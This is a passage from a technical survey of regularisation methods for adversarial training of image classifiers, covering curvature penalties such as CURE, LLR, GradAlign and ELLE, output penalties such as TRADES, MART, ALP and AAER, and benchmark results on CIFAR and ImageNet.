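Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured how adversarial training changes the loss surface. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples and computed the eigenvalues of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The extra training made the eigenvalues much smaller. It also made strong attacks only slightly more effective than weak ones. At ε = 4/255, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20 before the extra training, and 61.0% and 56.9% after it.

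Their theory explains why low curvature might itself make a network robust. Suppose the loss near a picture is quadratic, with gradient g and largest eigenvalue ν, and that it must rise by c to change the label. The shortest perturbation that changes the label then has a Euclidean length of at least

(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this bound is 1 for a surface with no curvature, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12. It is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between these two directions was 0.90 in the adversarially trained network, so the bound should be fairly tight there.

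CURE, short for curvature regularisation, tests this theory by penalising curvature without training on adversarial examples at all. Measuring every eigenvalue would take too long, so CURE picks one direction in which the curvature is usually high, the sign of the gradient:

penalty = ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖², with z = sign(∇ₓL(x)) scaled to length 1

For each batch, the trainer computes the gradient at x and then at x + hz, and updates the weights to reduce L(x) plus a multiple of the penalty. The distance h must be large enough to cross from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next, because the second derivatives of the logits are zero inside each piece. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used h = 1.5 on CIFAR-10. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this moves every coordinate by about 7/255, almost the full budget.

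After 20 epochs of CURE, a ResNet-18 had 36.3% accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a wide residual network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. The abstract's phrase "on par with adversarial training" is generous for gaps of four to seven points. The robustness still seems real, because a 100-step PGD attack lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD.

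### LLR: penalising the largest departure from a straight line

CURE checks one direction, while local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches for the point where the linear approximation is worst. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define

γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|

The loss at any point in the box is then at most L(x) + |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ, so a trainer can limit the damage by keeping all three terms small. For each batch, LLR does the following:

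1. Start from a random perturbation and take several gradient steps to increase the gap inside the bars. Call the result δ*.
2. Update the weights on L(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·∇ₓL(x)|, using the gap at δ* as the estimate of γ.

Qin and colleagues chose this measure after calculating γ for PGD-AT networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Robust accuracy was 0% with one or two steps, 45.91% with four and 46.14% with sixteen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, however, trained successfully with PGD-2, and they attribute the difference mainly to their learning-rate schedule and the attack's update rule.

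The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a wide residual network at ε = 8/255. Both attacks used 200 steps and 20 restarts, and the multi-targeted one tries every wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

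LLR trails PGD-AT by one point under the weaker attack and leads it by 2.3 under the stronger one. Gradient masking would produce the opposite pattern. LLR saved little computation here because its search took ten steps per batch.

On ImageNet, LLR needed two steps, compared with 30 for PGD-AT, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36. At ε = 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, while PGD-AT had 39.7%. The test covered 1,000 images and omitted the multi-targeted attack. Some of the lead may come from robust overfitting in PGD-AT, because both networks trained for 110 epochs. Rice and colleagues later found that long training on ImageNet greatly reduced robust accuracy. At 16/255, both networks had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

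### GradAlign: keeping the gradient's direction

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, turns their measure of gradient alignment into a penalty:

penalty = 1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)), with η drawn uniformly from the box

Unlike CURE and LLR in their original forms, GradAlign is used with adversarial training. Each training step makes an FGSM example x + δ, computes the loss gradients at x and x + η, and updates the weights to reduce L(x + δ) plus λ times the penalty.

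GradAlign considers only the gradient's direction, which suits FGSM because FGSM depends on the signs of the gradient but not its magnitude. In logistic regression, where FGSM is exact, the gradient always lies along the weight vector, so GradAlign's penalty is zero. The other three methods would penalise the loss's curvature even though it does not affect FGSM's accuracy there.

The extra computation comes from the weight update. The penalty is computed from input gradients, so the optimiser has to differentiate those gradients again with respect to the weights. With one weight and the loss (θx − y)²/2, the input gradient is θ(θx − y). Its derivative with respect to θ is 2θx − y, a mixed second derivative of the loss. In a deep network, this means running a backward pass through an earlier backward pass, which is called double backpropagation. This accounts for GradAlign's threefold slowdown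 relative to FGSM. It also takes more memory, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to reduce the batch size on ImageNet.

GradAlign prevented the collapse at budgets where RS-FGSM lost all robustness. The figures are accuracies of the final ResNet-18 under PGD-50-10, averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset and budget | RS-FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.10% | 47.58% | 50.04% |
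| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 28.88% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.00% | 42.08% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 24.04% | 38.32% |

The robustness on CIFAR-10 persists under AutoAttack, but accuracy falls to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. The SVHN result at 12/255 is weaker than it looks, since always predicting the most common label would give 18.50% accuracy. GradAlign also prevented a collapse on CIFAR-10 at 32/255, but clean accuracy was only 23.07%.

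The ImageNet evidence is inconclusive. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run at 6/255, RS-FGSM collapsed to 0.1%, while plain FGSM reached 20.6% without the penalty and 20.3% with it. At the same budget, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed and RS-FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their run with other seeds, so the contradiction may come from chance or from differences in the training schedule.

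Other gradient penalties can also stabilise FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added CURE's penalty to FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and got 47.25% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, and 25.38% at 16/255. Penalising the length of the input gradient instead gave 46.69% at 8/255, less than a point lower, but only 13.64% at 16/255.

De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM, which uses strong noise instead of a penalty, matched GradAlign on CIFAR-10 with about a third of the computation. A penalty may still be worth the extra computation for larger perturbation budgets or longer training, because later experiments found that N-FGSM can also collapse in those settings.

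### ELLE: replacing gradients with losses

Those experiments come from Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, who wanted a curvature penalty without double backpropagation. Their method, ELLE, uses the fact that a linear function of a mixture equals the same mixture of the function's values. For each picture it does the following:

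1. Compute the ordinary FGSM example x + δ.
2. Draw two random points xₐ and x_b from the box, and a random α between 0 and 1.
3. Form the mixture x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b.
4. Compute E = (L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b))².
5. Update the weights on L(x + δ) + λE.

If the loss is smooth, the quantity inside the square is approximately −α(1 − α)/2 · vᵀHv, where v = xₐ − x_b. ELLE therefore measures curvature along the line between the two points using only loss values. The penalty contains no input gradient, so the optimiser just differentiates three ordinary losses with respect to the weights.

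ELLE still needs more computation than FGSM. Its three extra points require forward passes and then a backward pass, so each update processes two and a half times as many pictures. A graphics card can process the three points together as one large batch, and on an A100, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that ELLE trained in less than half the time of CURE, LLR or GradAlign. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that the overhead depended heavily on the card, with newer cards handling the large batch faster.

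A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. It starts with λ = 0, sets λ to its maximum whenever E is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and otherwise lets λ decay. ELLE-A limits the penalty because ELLE kept E about ten times lower than FGSM did during the first 15 epochs, when FGSM had not yet collapsed and the penalty was unnecessary.

The table gives ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations between runs.

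| Method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 42.18 ± 0.20% | 16.92 ± 0.20% | 42.81 ± 9.62% |
| CURE | 43.60 ± 0.17% | 18.25 ± 0.45% | 52.49 ± 0.04% |
| GradAlign | 44.66 ± 0.21% | 17.46 ± 1.71% | 44.35 ± 15.32% |
| ELLE | 42.78 ± 0.95% | 18.28 ± 0.17% | 59.73 ± 0.16% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32 ± 0.04% | 18.03 ± 0.15% | 59.21 ± 1.23% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95 ± 0.11% | 24.77 ± 0.26% | 59.64 ± 0.46% |

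ELLE is faster than the older penalties and has much better clean accuracy at 16/255, but it is not clearly more robust. PGD-10 training is more robust than all of them, by more than two points at 8/255 and more than six at 16/255, so a straighter loss surface does not make single-step training as robust as ten-step training.

ELLE can also supplement a noisy start. In one experiment at 12/255, adding ELLE to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.18% to 26.35%.

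### Why a low penalty does not guarantee robustness

A loss surface with little curvature can still be steep, so penalising curvature does not by itself guarantee robustness. A linear classifier's score has no curvature, but if the weights are large, a small perturbation can change the predicted label. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign's penalty to ordinary training on clean images, the network gained little robustness. The penalty made one-step attacks accurate, but the network still had to train on the adversarial examples they produced to resist such attacks.

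LLR and CURE do better without adversarial examples because their penalties depend on the size of the curvature, and limiting the curvature of cross-entropy also limits its slope. Take a two-class model with score s and probability p for the right class. The slope of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), and its second derivative is p(1 − p). The squared slope is (1 − p)/p times the curvature, so when p is not small, low curvature implies a gentle slope. Qin and colleagues prove a similar bound for more classes, up to an approximation error. In their CIFAR-10 tests, LLR without the slope term (μ = 0) reached 49.38% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 51.13% for the full method.

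Even with a penalty on the size of the curvature, protection depends on how well the search finds the worst point. Qin and colleagues trained two networks with μ = 0, one using two search steps for γ and the other using one. Robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack was 44.50% with two steps and 1.60% with one. The one-step network still had a clean accuracy of 93.03%, and a plot of its loss around a test picture looked smooth. One step probably rarely reached the worst point, so the measured gap could stay small while the loss curved elsewhere. That curvature would be easy to miss in a plot of two directions out of 3,072.

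Random sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose the loss curves only along the FGSM direction, with curvature κ. For the full FGSM step δ, the term δᵀHδ is then 3,072κε². A line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the FGSM direction, so the corresponding term in ELLE averages only (2/3)κε², about 1/4,600 as large. This matters because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that H has only a few large eigenvalues in real networks.

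Random points still work against catastrophic overfitting, probably because the collapse disturbs the gradient almost everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced GradAlign's random point with the FGSM point and found no substantial difference. GradAlign and ELLE can thus detect a widespread breakdown but could miss a narrower bend in the loss. Testing whether the finished network is robust requires strong attacks.

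Some methods limit the curvature at every point instead of sampling it. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network from bounds on its layers. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the network's bound is the sum of the layers' bounds. One can penalise this sum during training and then prove that no perturbation within a certain radius of an image changes its classification.

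Certified training instead calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box of allowed perturbations. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that such methods equalled or beat ELLE-A under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 20/255 and above. One of them, Exp-IBP, also gave provable robustness on a non-negligible share of test images, which no penalty at sampled points can provide.

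Low curvature may not be necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting either. In experiments with a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found that high local linearity might be sufficient but was not required.

### Penalty weights and seeds

The trainer must choose a weight for each penalty, and too small a weight lets the collapse return. Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied GradAlign's λ on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with three seeds per setting. With small values, some or all of the runs collapsed. The best value was 2, and values from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Above that range, accuracy declined slowly.

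A sixteenfold range is wide, but the right value also depends on the budget and the dataset. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on SVHN. They chose these values using test-set results, which may have slightly inflated the scores. In their tests, CURE's weight was more sensitive to the budget (700 at 8/255 and 20,000 at 16/255), partly because its penalty grows with the square of the gradient's length.

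ELLE's penalty weights are also in the thousands. Abad Rocamora and colleagues set λ to 5,000 in the experiment that tracked E during training, while Teymourian and colleagues followed a recommendation of 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They warn that setting λ too high can make the network's weights overflow, because E can become very large.

How much results vary between seeds depends on the set-up as well as the method. In the original experiments, GradAlign's clean accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 averaged 58.46%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points over five seeds. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it averaged 44.35% with a standard deviation of 15.32 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. The two groups used different maximum learning rates, 0.3 and 0.2, and may have used different penalty weights.

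## Penalising disagreement between clean and perturbed outputs

A curvature penalty keeps the loss nearly linear, but a linear loss can still be steep. Other methods limit how far an attack can move the network's predictions by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between its outputs on a clean image and on the perturbed version. With a multi-step attack, this brings small gains, some of which survive AutoAttack. With a weak attack, the network can also lower the penalty by making the attack miss perturbations that would change the output more.

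### TRADES: clean error plus boundary error

The best-known of these methods is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from an exact split of the robust error, the share of pictures that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without perturbation. Boundary error is the share it gets right without perturbation, but which lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the network's prediction. A network with 82% clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 47% has a natural error of 18% and a boundary error of 35%.

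Reducing natural error can increase robust error, and vice versa. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between two classes in segments of length ε. A classifier that follows this pattern has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong on half the points, and no perturbation changes its prediction, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

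Neither error has a useful gradient, because each picture counts as either 0 or 1. TRADES replaces both with smooth upper bounds. Suppose there are two classes, y = ±1, and the sign of a score f(x) gives the prediction. The logistic loss φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ) equals 1 at a = 0 and is larger when a is negative.

1. The network misclassifies x when f(x)y is negative, so φ(f(x)y) is at least 1 on every misclassified picture.
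2. A picture adds to the boundary error only if the box contains a point x′ whose score has the opposite sign, which makes f(x)f(x′) negative.
3. In that case φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. Its maximum over the box is therefore an upper bound on what the picture adds.

With more than two classes, cross-entropy takes the place of the natural error. As *THAT* (2021) explains, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the place of the boundary error:

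L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and β corresponds to 1/λ. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, without using the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so the attack has to start from random noise.

Raising β shifts the training objective from clean accuracy towards predictions that hardly depend on the picture. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a clean picture, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after the attack. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.097. The total, with the divergence multiplied by β, is 0.45 for β = 1 and 0.94 for β = 6. A network that gives every class a probability of one third on every picture has no divergence and a cross-entropy of 1.10. Once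 β exceeds about 7.7, this useless network has the lower total.

### MART: more weight on misclassified pictures

TRADES pulls the perturbed output towards the clean output even when the clean output is wrong. MART, a 2020 method by Yisen Wang and colleagues, instead trains the perturbed picture on its true label, as PGD-AT does, and gives the divergence a different weight for each picture:

BCE(x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

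Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds the term −log(1 − q) to the usual loss, where q is the highest probability of any wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is 0.1 for a clean picture that the network classifies correctly with 90% confidence, and 0.8 for one where the right class gets 20%. This weight changes gradually with confidence, although Wang and Liu summarise MART as applying the boundary error only to misclassified pictures.

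### TRADES and MART under AutoAttack

The large lead that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES disappeared in 2020, when Rice and colleagues stopped PGD-AT at its best checkpoint.

More recently, Wang and colleagues trained each of the three methods three times and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy from each run. The table gives average accuracies under AutoAttack. The 2025 paper by Wang and Liu lists identical ResNet-18 averages, so the two papers count as one experiment.

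| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.74% | 47.62% | 46.70% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 50.96% | 51.88% | 50.89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.02% | 24.51% | 25.00% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 27.27% | 27.71% | 27.97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.07% | 16.60% | 17.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 20.00% | 20.02% | 21.07% |

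TRADES leads PGD-AT by 0.9 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with both networks. The standard deviations are between 0.17 and 0.37 points, so the lead is probably real. However, TRADES has lower clean accuracy, by 3.3 points on the ResNet-18 and 2.1 on the wide network. MART loses about 5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gains no robustness there. Its clearest gain is a 1.1-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet with the wide network.

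MART looks better under the weaker PGD-10 attack. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, its accuracy was 53.61%, compared with 52.14% for TRADES and 51.81% for PGD-AT. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered MART's accuracy by only 0.8 points. The C&W attack, which uses a loss based on the difference between logits, lowered it to 48.66%, almost the same as PGD-AT's 48.51%. MART's advantage is therefore mostly limited to attacks on cross-entropy. This is a mild form of gradient masking. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy may have increased the advantage.

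*THAT* suggests that TRADES might do worse with many classes because classes with almost no probability account for most of its objective. In the table, the lead of TRADES over PGD-AT shrinks between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet on both networks. But Wang and Liu also trained the ResNet-18 with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and there TRADES trailed PGD-AT by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but led by 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. The number of classes therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

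Weight averaging may be a better use of effort than either penalty. Wang and Liu list 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PGD-AT with averaged weights. The comparison with TRADES is only approximate, because the network was the closely related PreActResNet-18 rather than a ResNet-18, and the training set-up also differed. A fair test would use weight averaging with all three methods.

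### Allowing the output to change evenly

Wang and Liu argue that pushing the clean and perturbed outputs too close together makes the network treat perturbations as noise. Their method, RPAT, lets the output change but penalises uneven change. It adds a third point halfway between the clean picture and the perturbed one, and asks for logits halfway between those at the two ends:

penalty = mean squared entry of 2(2z(x + δ/2) − z(x) − z(x + δ))

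If a single logit is 5 on the clean image and 3 on the perturbed one, the RPAT penalty is zero when the logit is 4 at the midpoint and 16 when it is still 5 there. A penalty on the squared change would be 4 in both cases. The RPAT penalty is similar to the curvature penalties, but it measures the logits along the attack direction rather than the loss.

Adding RPAT to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00% and clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20%. RPAT improved robustness slightly more than TRADES did. Adding RPAT to TRADES lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 47.62% to 47.47%, so the gains from the two penalties do not simply add up.

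### Adversarial logit pairing

The main warning about output penalties comes from a method that preceded TRADES. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in 2018. It adds the squared distance between clean and perturbed logits to an adversarial training loss:

λ‖z(x) − z(x + δ)‖²

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported that ALP, the method it is named for, raised ImageNet accuracy under a white-box PGD attack from 1.5% to 27.9%, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. This would have been remarkable, since adversarial training had hardly worked on ImageNet until then.

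Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the defence by running PGD for many more steps within the same perturbation budget, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The loss surface around the test pictures was bumpy, so a short attack tended to get stuck before it reached a damaging perturbation. Mosbach and colleagues found, also in 2018, that ALP can add some robustness, especially when combined with ordinary adversarial training, but much less than the original paper claimed. Two variants that need less computation because they do not use adversarial examples only made damaging perturbations harder to find.

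The penalty measures disagreement only at the perturbation the training attack finds, so it can miss disagreement elsewhere in the box. In the one-dimensional loss from earlier, δ(8 − δ)/16, FGSM steps over the peak to a point with the same loss as the clean picture. If the outputs at those two points also match, the penalty is zero. A network can therefore lower the penalty either by keeping its outputs nearly constant over the whole box or by bending the loss so that the attack ends at a perturbation that barely changes the output. A stronger training attack makes the second option harder.

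TRADES can have the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs appear more robust than they are, and compares this with the gradient masking that led researchers to abandon logit pairing. AutoAttack results show that the robustness of TRADES is usually real, but a PGD score alone does not show whether a particular run is an exception.

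### Output penalties with a single attack step

Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, tested whether TRADES and ALP could prevent the collapse of single-step training. They added each penalty to RS-FGSM and to N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD-50-10.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
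|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM, TRADES with β = 1 | 35.56% | 0.86% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM, TRADES with β = 6 | 11.29% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| RS-FGSM, ALP with weight 1 | 46.59% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% |
| N-FGSM, TRADES with β = 1 | 41.24% | 16.40% | 0.12% |
| N-FGSM, TRADES with β = 6 | 49.56% | 35.98% | 26.13% |
| N-FGSM, ALP with weight 1 | 48.32% | 33.36% | 23.46% |

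Neither penalty prevented the collapse with RS-FGSM. At 8/255, the stronger TRADES penalty made the network less robust than the weaker one, while clean accuracy rose to 90.72%, compared with 83.91% for plain RS-FGSM. Training had evidently lowered the penalty without making the network robust to strong attacks.

N-FGSM with β = 6 gave the best result at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was also higher than N-FGSM's alone (83.23% against 80.48%). But Lin and colleagues give no AutoAttack score or measure of spread for this version, and the advantage disappears at the larger budgets.

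### GAT: steering the attack by the output difference

GAT (guided adversarial training), a 2020 method by Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues, uses the same squared output difference to make the attack and to train on it. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Start from random noise of ε/2 or −ε/2 in every coordinate.
2. Take one sign step that raises L(x + δ, y) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖², and clip the result to the budget.
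3. Update the weights to lower L(x, y) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖².

The extra term steers a single step towards perturbations that change the output a lot, which are the ones the training penalty can correct. Its gradient tends to extend whatever change the noise began. If the noise lowered the probability of the right class from 0.70 to 0.65, the term pushes it lower still, but if the noise raised it to 0.75, the term pushes it higher, which works against the cross-entropy.

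The classification loss uses only clean images, so GAT's robustness depends entirely on the penalty and the quality of the training attack. This works at 8/255, where GAT reached 49.15% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. The training attack fails at larger budgets, and GAT lost almost all its robustness at 16/255 in tests by de Jorge and colleagues. Clean accuracy in those tests rose from 76.75% at 8/255 to 82.17% at 16/255, according to figures reprinted by Lin and colleagues. A harder training attack should lower clean accuracy, so the rise suggests that the attack had stopped finding difficult examples.

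### NuAT: treating the batch as a matrix

NuAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the squared difference with a nuclear norm. It arranges the output changes for a batch in a matrix D, with one row for each picture and one column for each class, and trains on

L(x, y) + λ‖D‖_*

The nuclear norm ‖D‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along perpendicular directions. Suppose a batch has two pictures and two classes. If the attack changes the outputs by (3, 0) for both pictures, the only nonzero singular value is √18, so the nuclear norm is about 4.24. If it changes them by (3, 0) for one picture and (0, 3) for the other, the singular values are 3 and 3, so the norm is 6, although the sum of squared changes is 18 in both cases.

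The nuclear norm therefore penalises a varied set of changes more than a shared one of the same total size. This is the opposite of Pan's description, which says it penalises differences concentrated in a few directions. The norm is never smaller than the square root of the sum of squared changes, so keeping it low also keeps the overall difference low. According to Pan, NuAT also includes the nuclear norm in the attack's objective on alternate training steps.

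On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NuAT's robustness is genuine, since it nearly matched weight-averaged PGD-AT under AutoAttack in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, it kept only 14.41% accuracy under AutoAttack but 17.66% under the gradient-based constraint-relaxation attack, which is usually the stronger of the two. This reversal suggests that NuAT's gradients were misleading in at least some runs.

An ablation by Pan suggests that the squared difference can provide most of the robustness gain. The ablation used a loss that combines both penalties. Three CIFAR-100 runs without the nuclear norm averaged 25.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and four runs with a small weight on it averaged 26.1%. The standard deviation of those four runs was 0.39 points, so the nuclear norm's contribution is hard to distinguish from chance.

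Pan also warns against comparing the perturbed output with the output at the attack's random start instead of the output on the clean image. FGSM-PGI makes a similar comparison. Pan argues that such a penalty flattens the direction the attack uses, which masks the gradient. The evidence for this is weak, because one run with such a penalty still reached 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

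### AAER: examples whose loss falls after the attack

An attack step is supposed to raise the loss. Lin and colleagues call a training picture an abnormal adversarial example if the step lowers it:

L(x + η) > L(x + η + δ)

Here η is the random start and δ the attack step. The one-dimensional loss is 0.75 at a start of 2, and a step of 10, clipped to the edge of the box at 8, lowers it to 0.

They counted these abnormal examples during an RS-FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, which collapsed in the ninth epoch. A few existed before the collapse, and the loss surface around them was visibly less linear than around other images. Their number grew 19-fold in the ninth epoch and was about 66 times its earlier level by the tenth. In batch-level measurements, robust accuracy fell to almost zero within 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

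This timing does not show that abnormal examples cause the collapse, because a distorted loss surface would produce them anyway. Removing them from training is a better test, and it delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on them therefore probably speeds up the distortion without being its only source.

Their method, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), adds the following penalty to the loss:

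AAER = λ₁(n/m) · [λ₂A + λ₃ max(V_a − V_n, 0)]

- n is the number of abnormal examples among the m pictures in the batch.
- A is the average fall in loss over the abnormal examples.
- V_a and V_n are the average squared changes in the logits during the step, for abnormal and normal examples.

Suppose a batch has four pictures, and one of them has logits of 2, 1 and 0 at the random start, where the first class is correct. Its loss there is 0.41. The attack step changes the logits to 5, 1 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.02. Cross-entropy alone would treat this as a picture that the network has already learned to defend, and would hardly change the weights. The loss has fallen by 0.38, and the squared change in the logits is 3² = 9. If the other three pictures are normal and their squared changes average 1, the settings for RS-FGSM at 8/255 (λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 2.5 and λ₃ = 1.5) give

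AAER = ¼ · [2.5 × 0.38 + 1.5 × (9 − 1)] = 3.2

Almost all of this penalty comes from the logits. If the normal images' logits had changed just as much, the penalty would be 0.24, from the fall in loss alone. With no abnormal examples, it would be zero.

The count n has no gradient, so the optimiser cannot reduce it directly. It acts as a multiplier that strengthens the other two parts when many examples are abnormal. The ablation at 16/255 is consistent with this. With the logit part alone, the network hardly learned, reaching 13.61% clean accuracy. Multiplying that part by the share of abnormal examples raised clean accuracy to 56.65% and gave 23.29% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10. Adding the fall in loss raised clean accuracy to 64.56% but robust accuracy only to 23.87%. Versions without the logit part collapsed.

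AutoAttack confirms that AAER prevents the collapse on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM with AAER | 43.22% | 26.75% | 17.03% |
| N-FGSM | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 44.79% | 30.76% | 20.18% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% |

AAER does make RS-FGSM more robust at 12/255 and 16/255. But N-FGSM without any penalty is more robust than RS-FGSM with AAER at every budget, so stronger noise improves robustness more than the penalty does. Adding AAER to N-FGSM gains about 0.4 points at the two smaller budgets and 1.1 points at 16/255, though the latter gain is smaller than the standard deviation of N-FGSM's own results at that budget (1.81 points).

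AAER works without noise. With plain FGSM from a zero start, it gave 46.66% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and 24.12% at 16/255, compared with 0% for FGSM alone. It also trains quickly, taking 11.2 seconds per epoch compared with 11.0 for RS-FGSM and 36.1 for GradAlign. However, it does not stop robust overfitting. After 200 epochs at 8/255, N-FGSM with AAER finished at 37.38%, hardly better than the 36.98% of N-FGSM alone.

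The penalty weights need careful tuning. Lin and colleagues set λ₂ and λ₃ separately for each dataset, budget and network, and at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM collapsed when λ₃ was 2.25 instead of 3.25. This sensitivity may explain why the method did worse in Pan and Yao's benchmark, where N-FGSM with AAER was less robust than plain N-FGSM on all three datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least one run must have lost most of its robustness. In a doctoral thesis of December 2025, Lin still maintains that suppressing abnormal examples can prevent collapse.

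## The methods compared under one protocol

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the training recipe can affect them as much as the method does. N-FGSM, which takes one step from an image with strong noise added, had 44.36% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original paper, after 30 epochs of training. Pan and Yao trained it for 100 epochs with averaged weights and smoothed labels, and it reached 47.77%. That 3.4-point difference is larger than the best fast method's lead over N-FGSM in their tests.

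### The FastAT Benchmark

In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark, for which they rewrote 19 fast methods and multi-step PGD-AT in one codebase. They wanted to remove three differences that make leaderboard entries hard to compare: the network, the training recipe and the use of extra data, which for some leading models means hundreds of millions of generated pictures. Every method follows the same protocol:

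- The network is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the similar PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.
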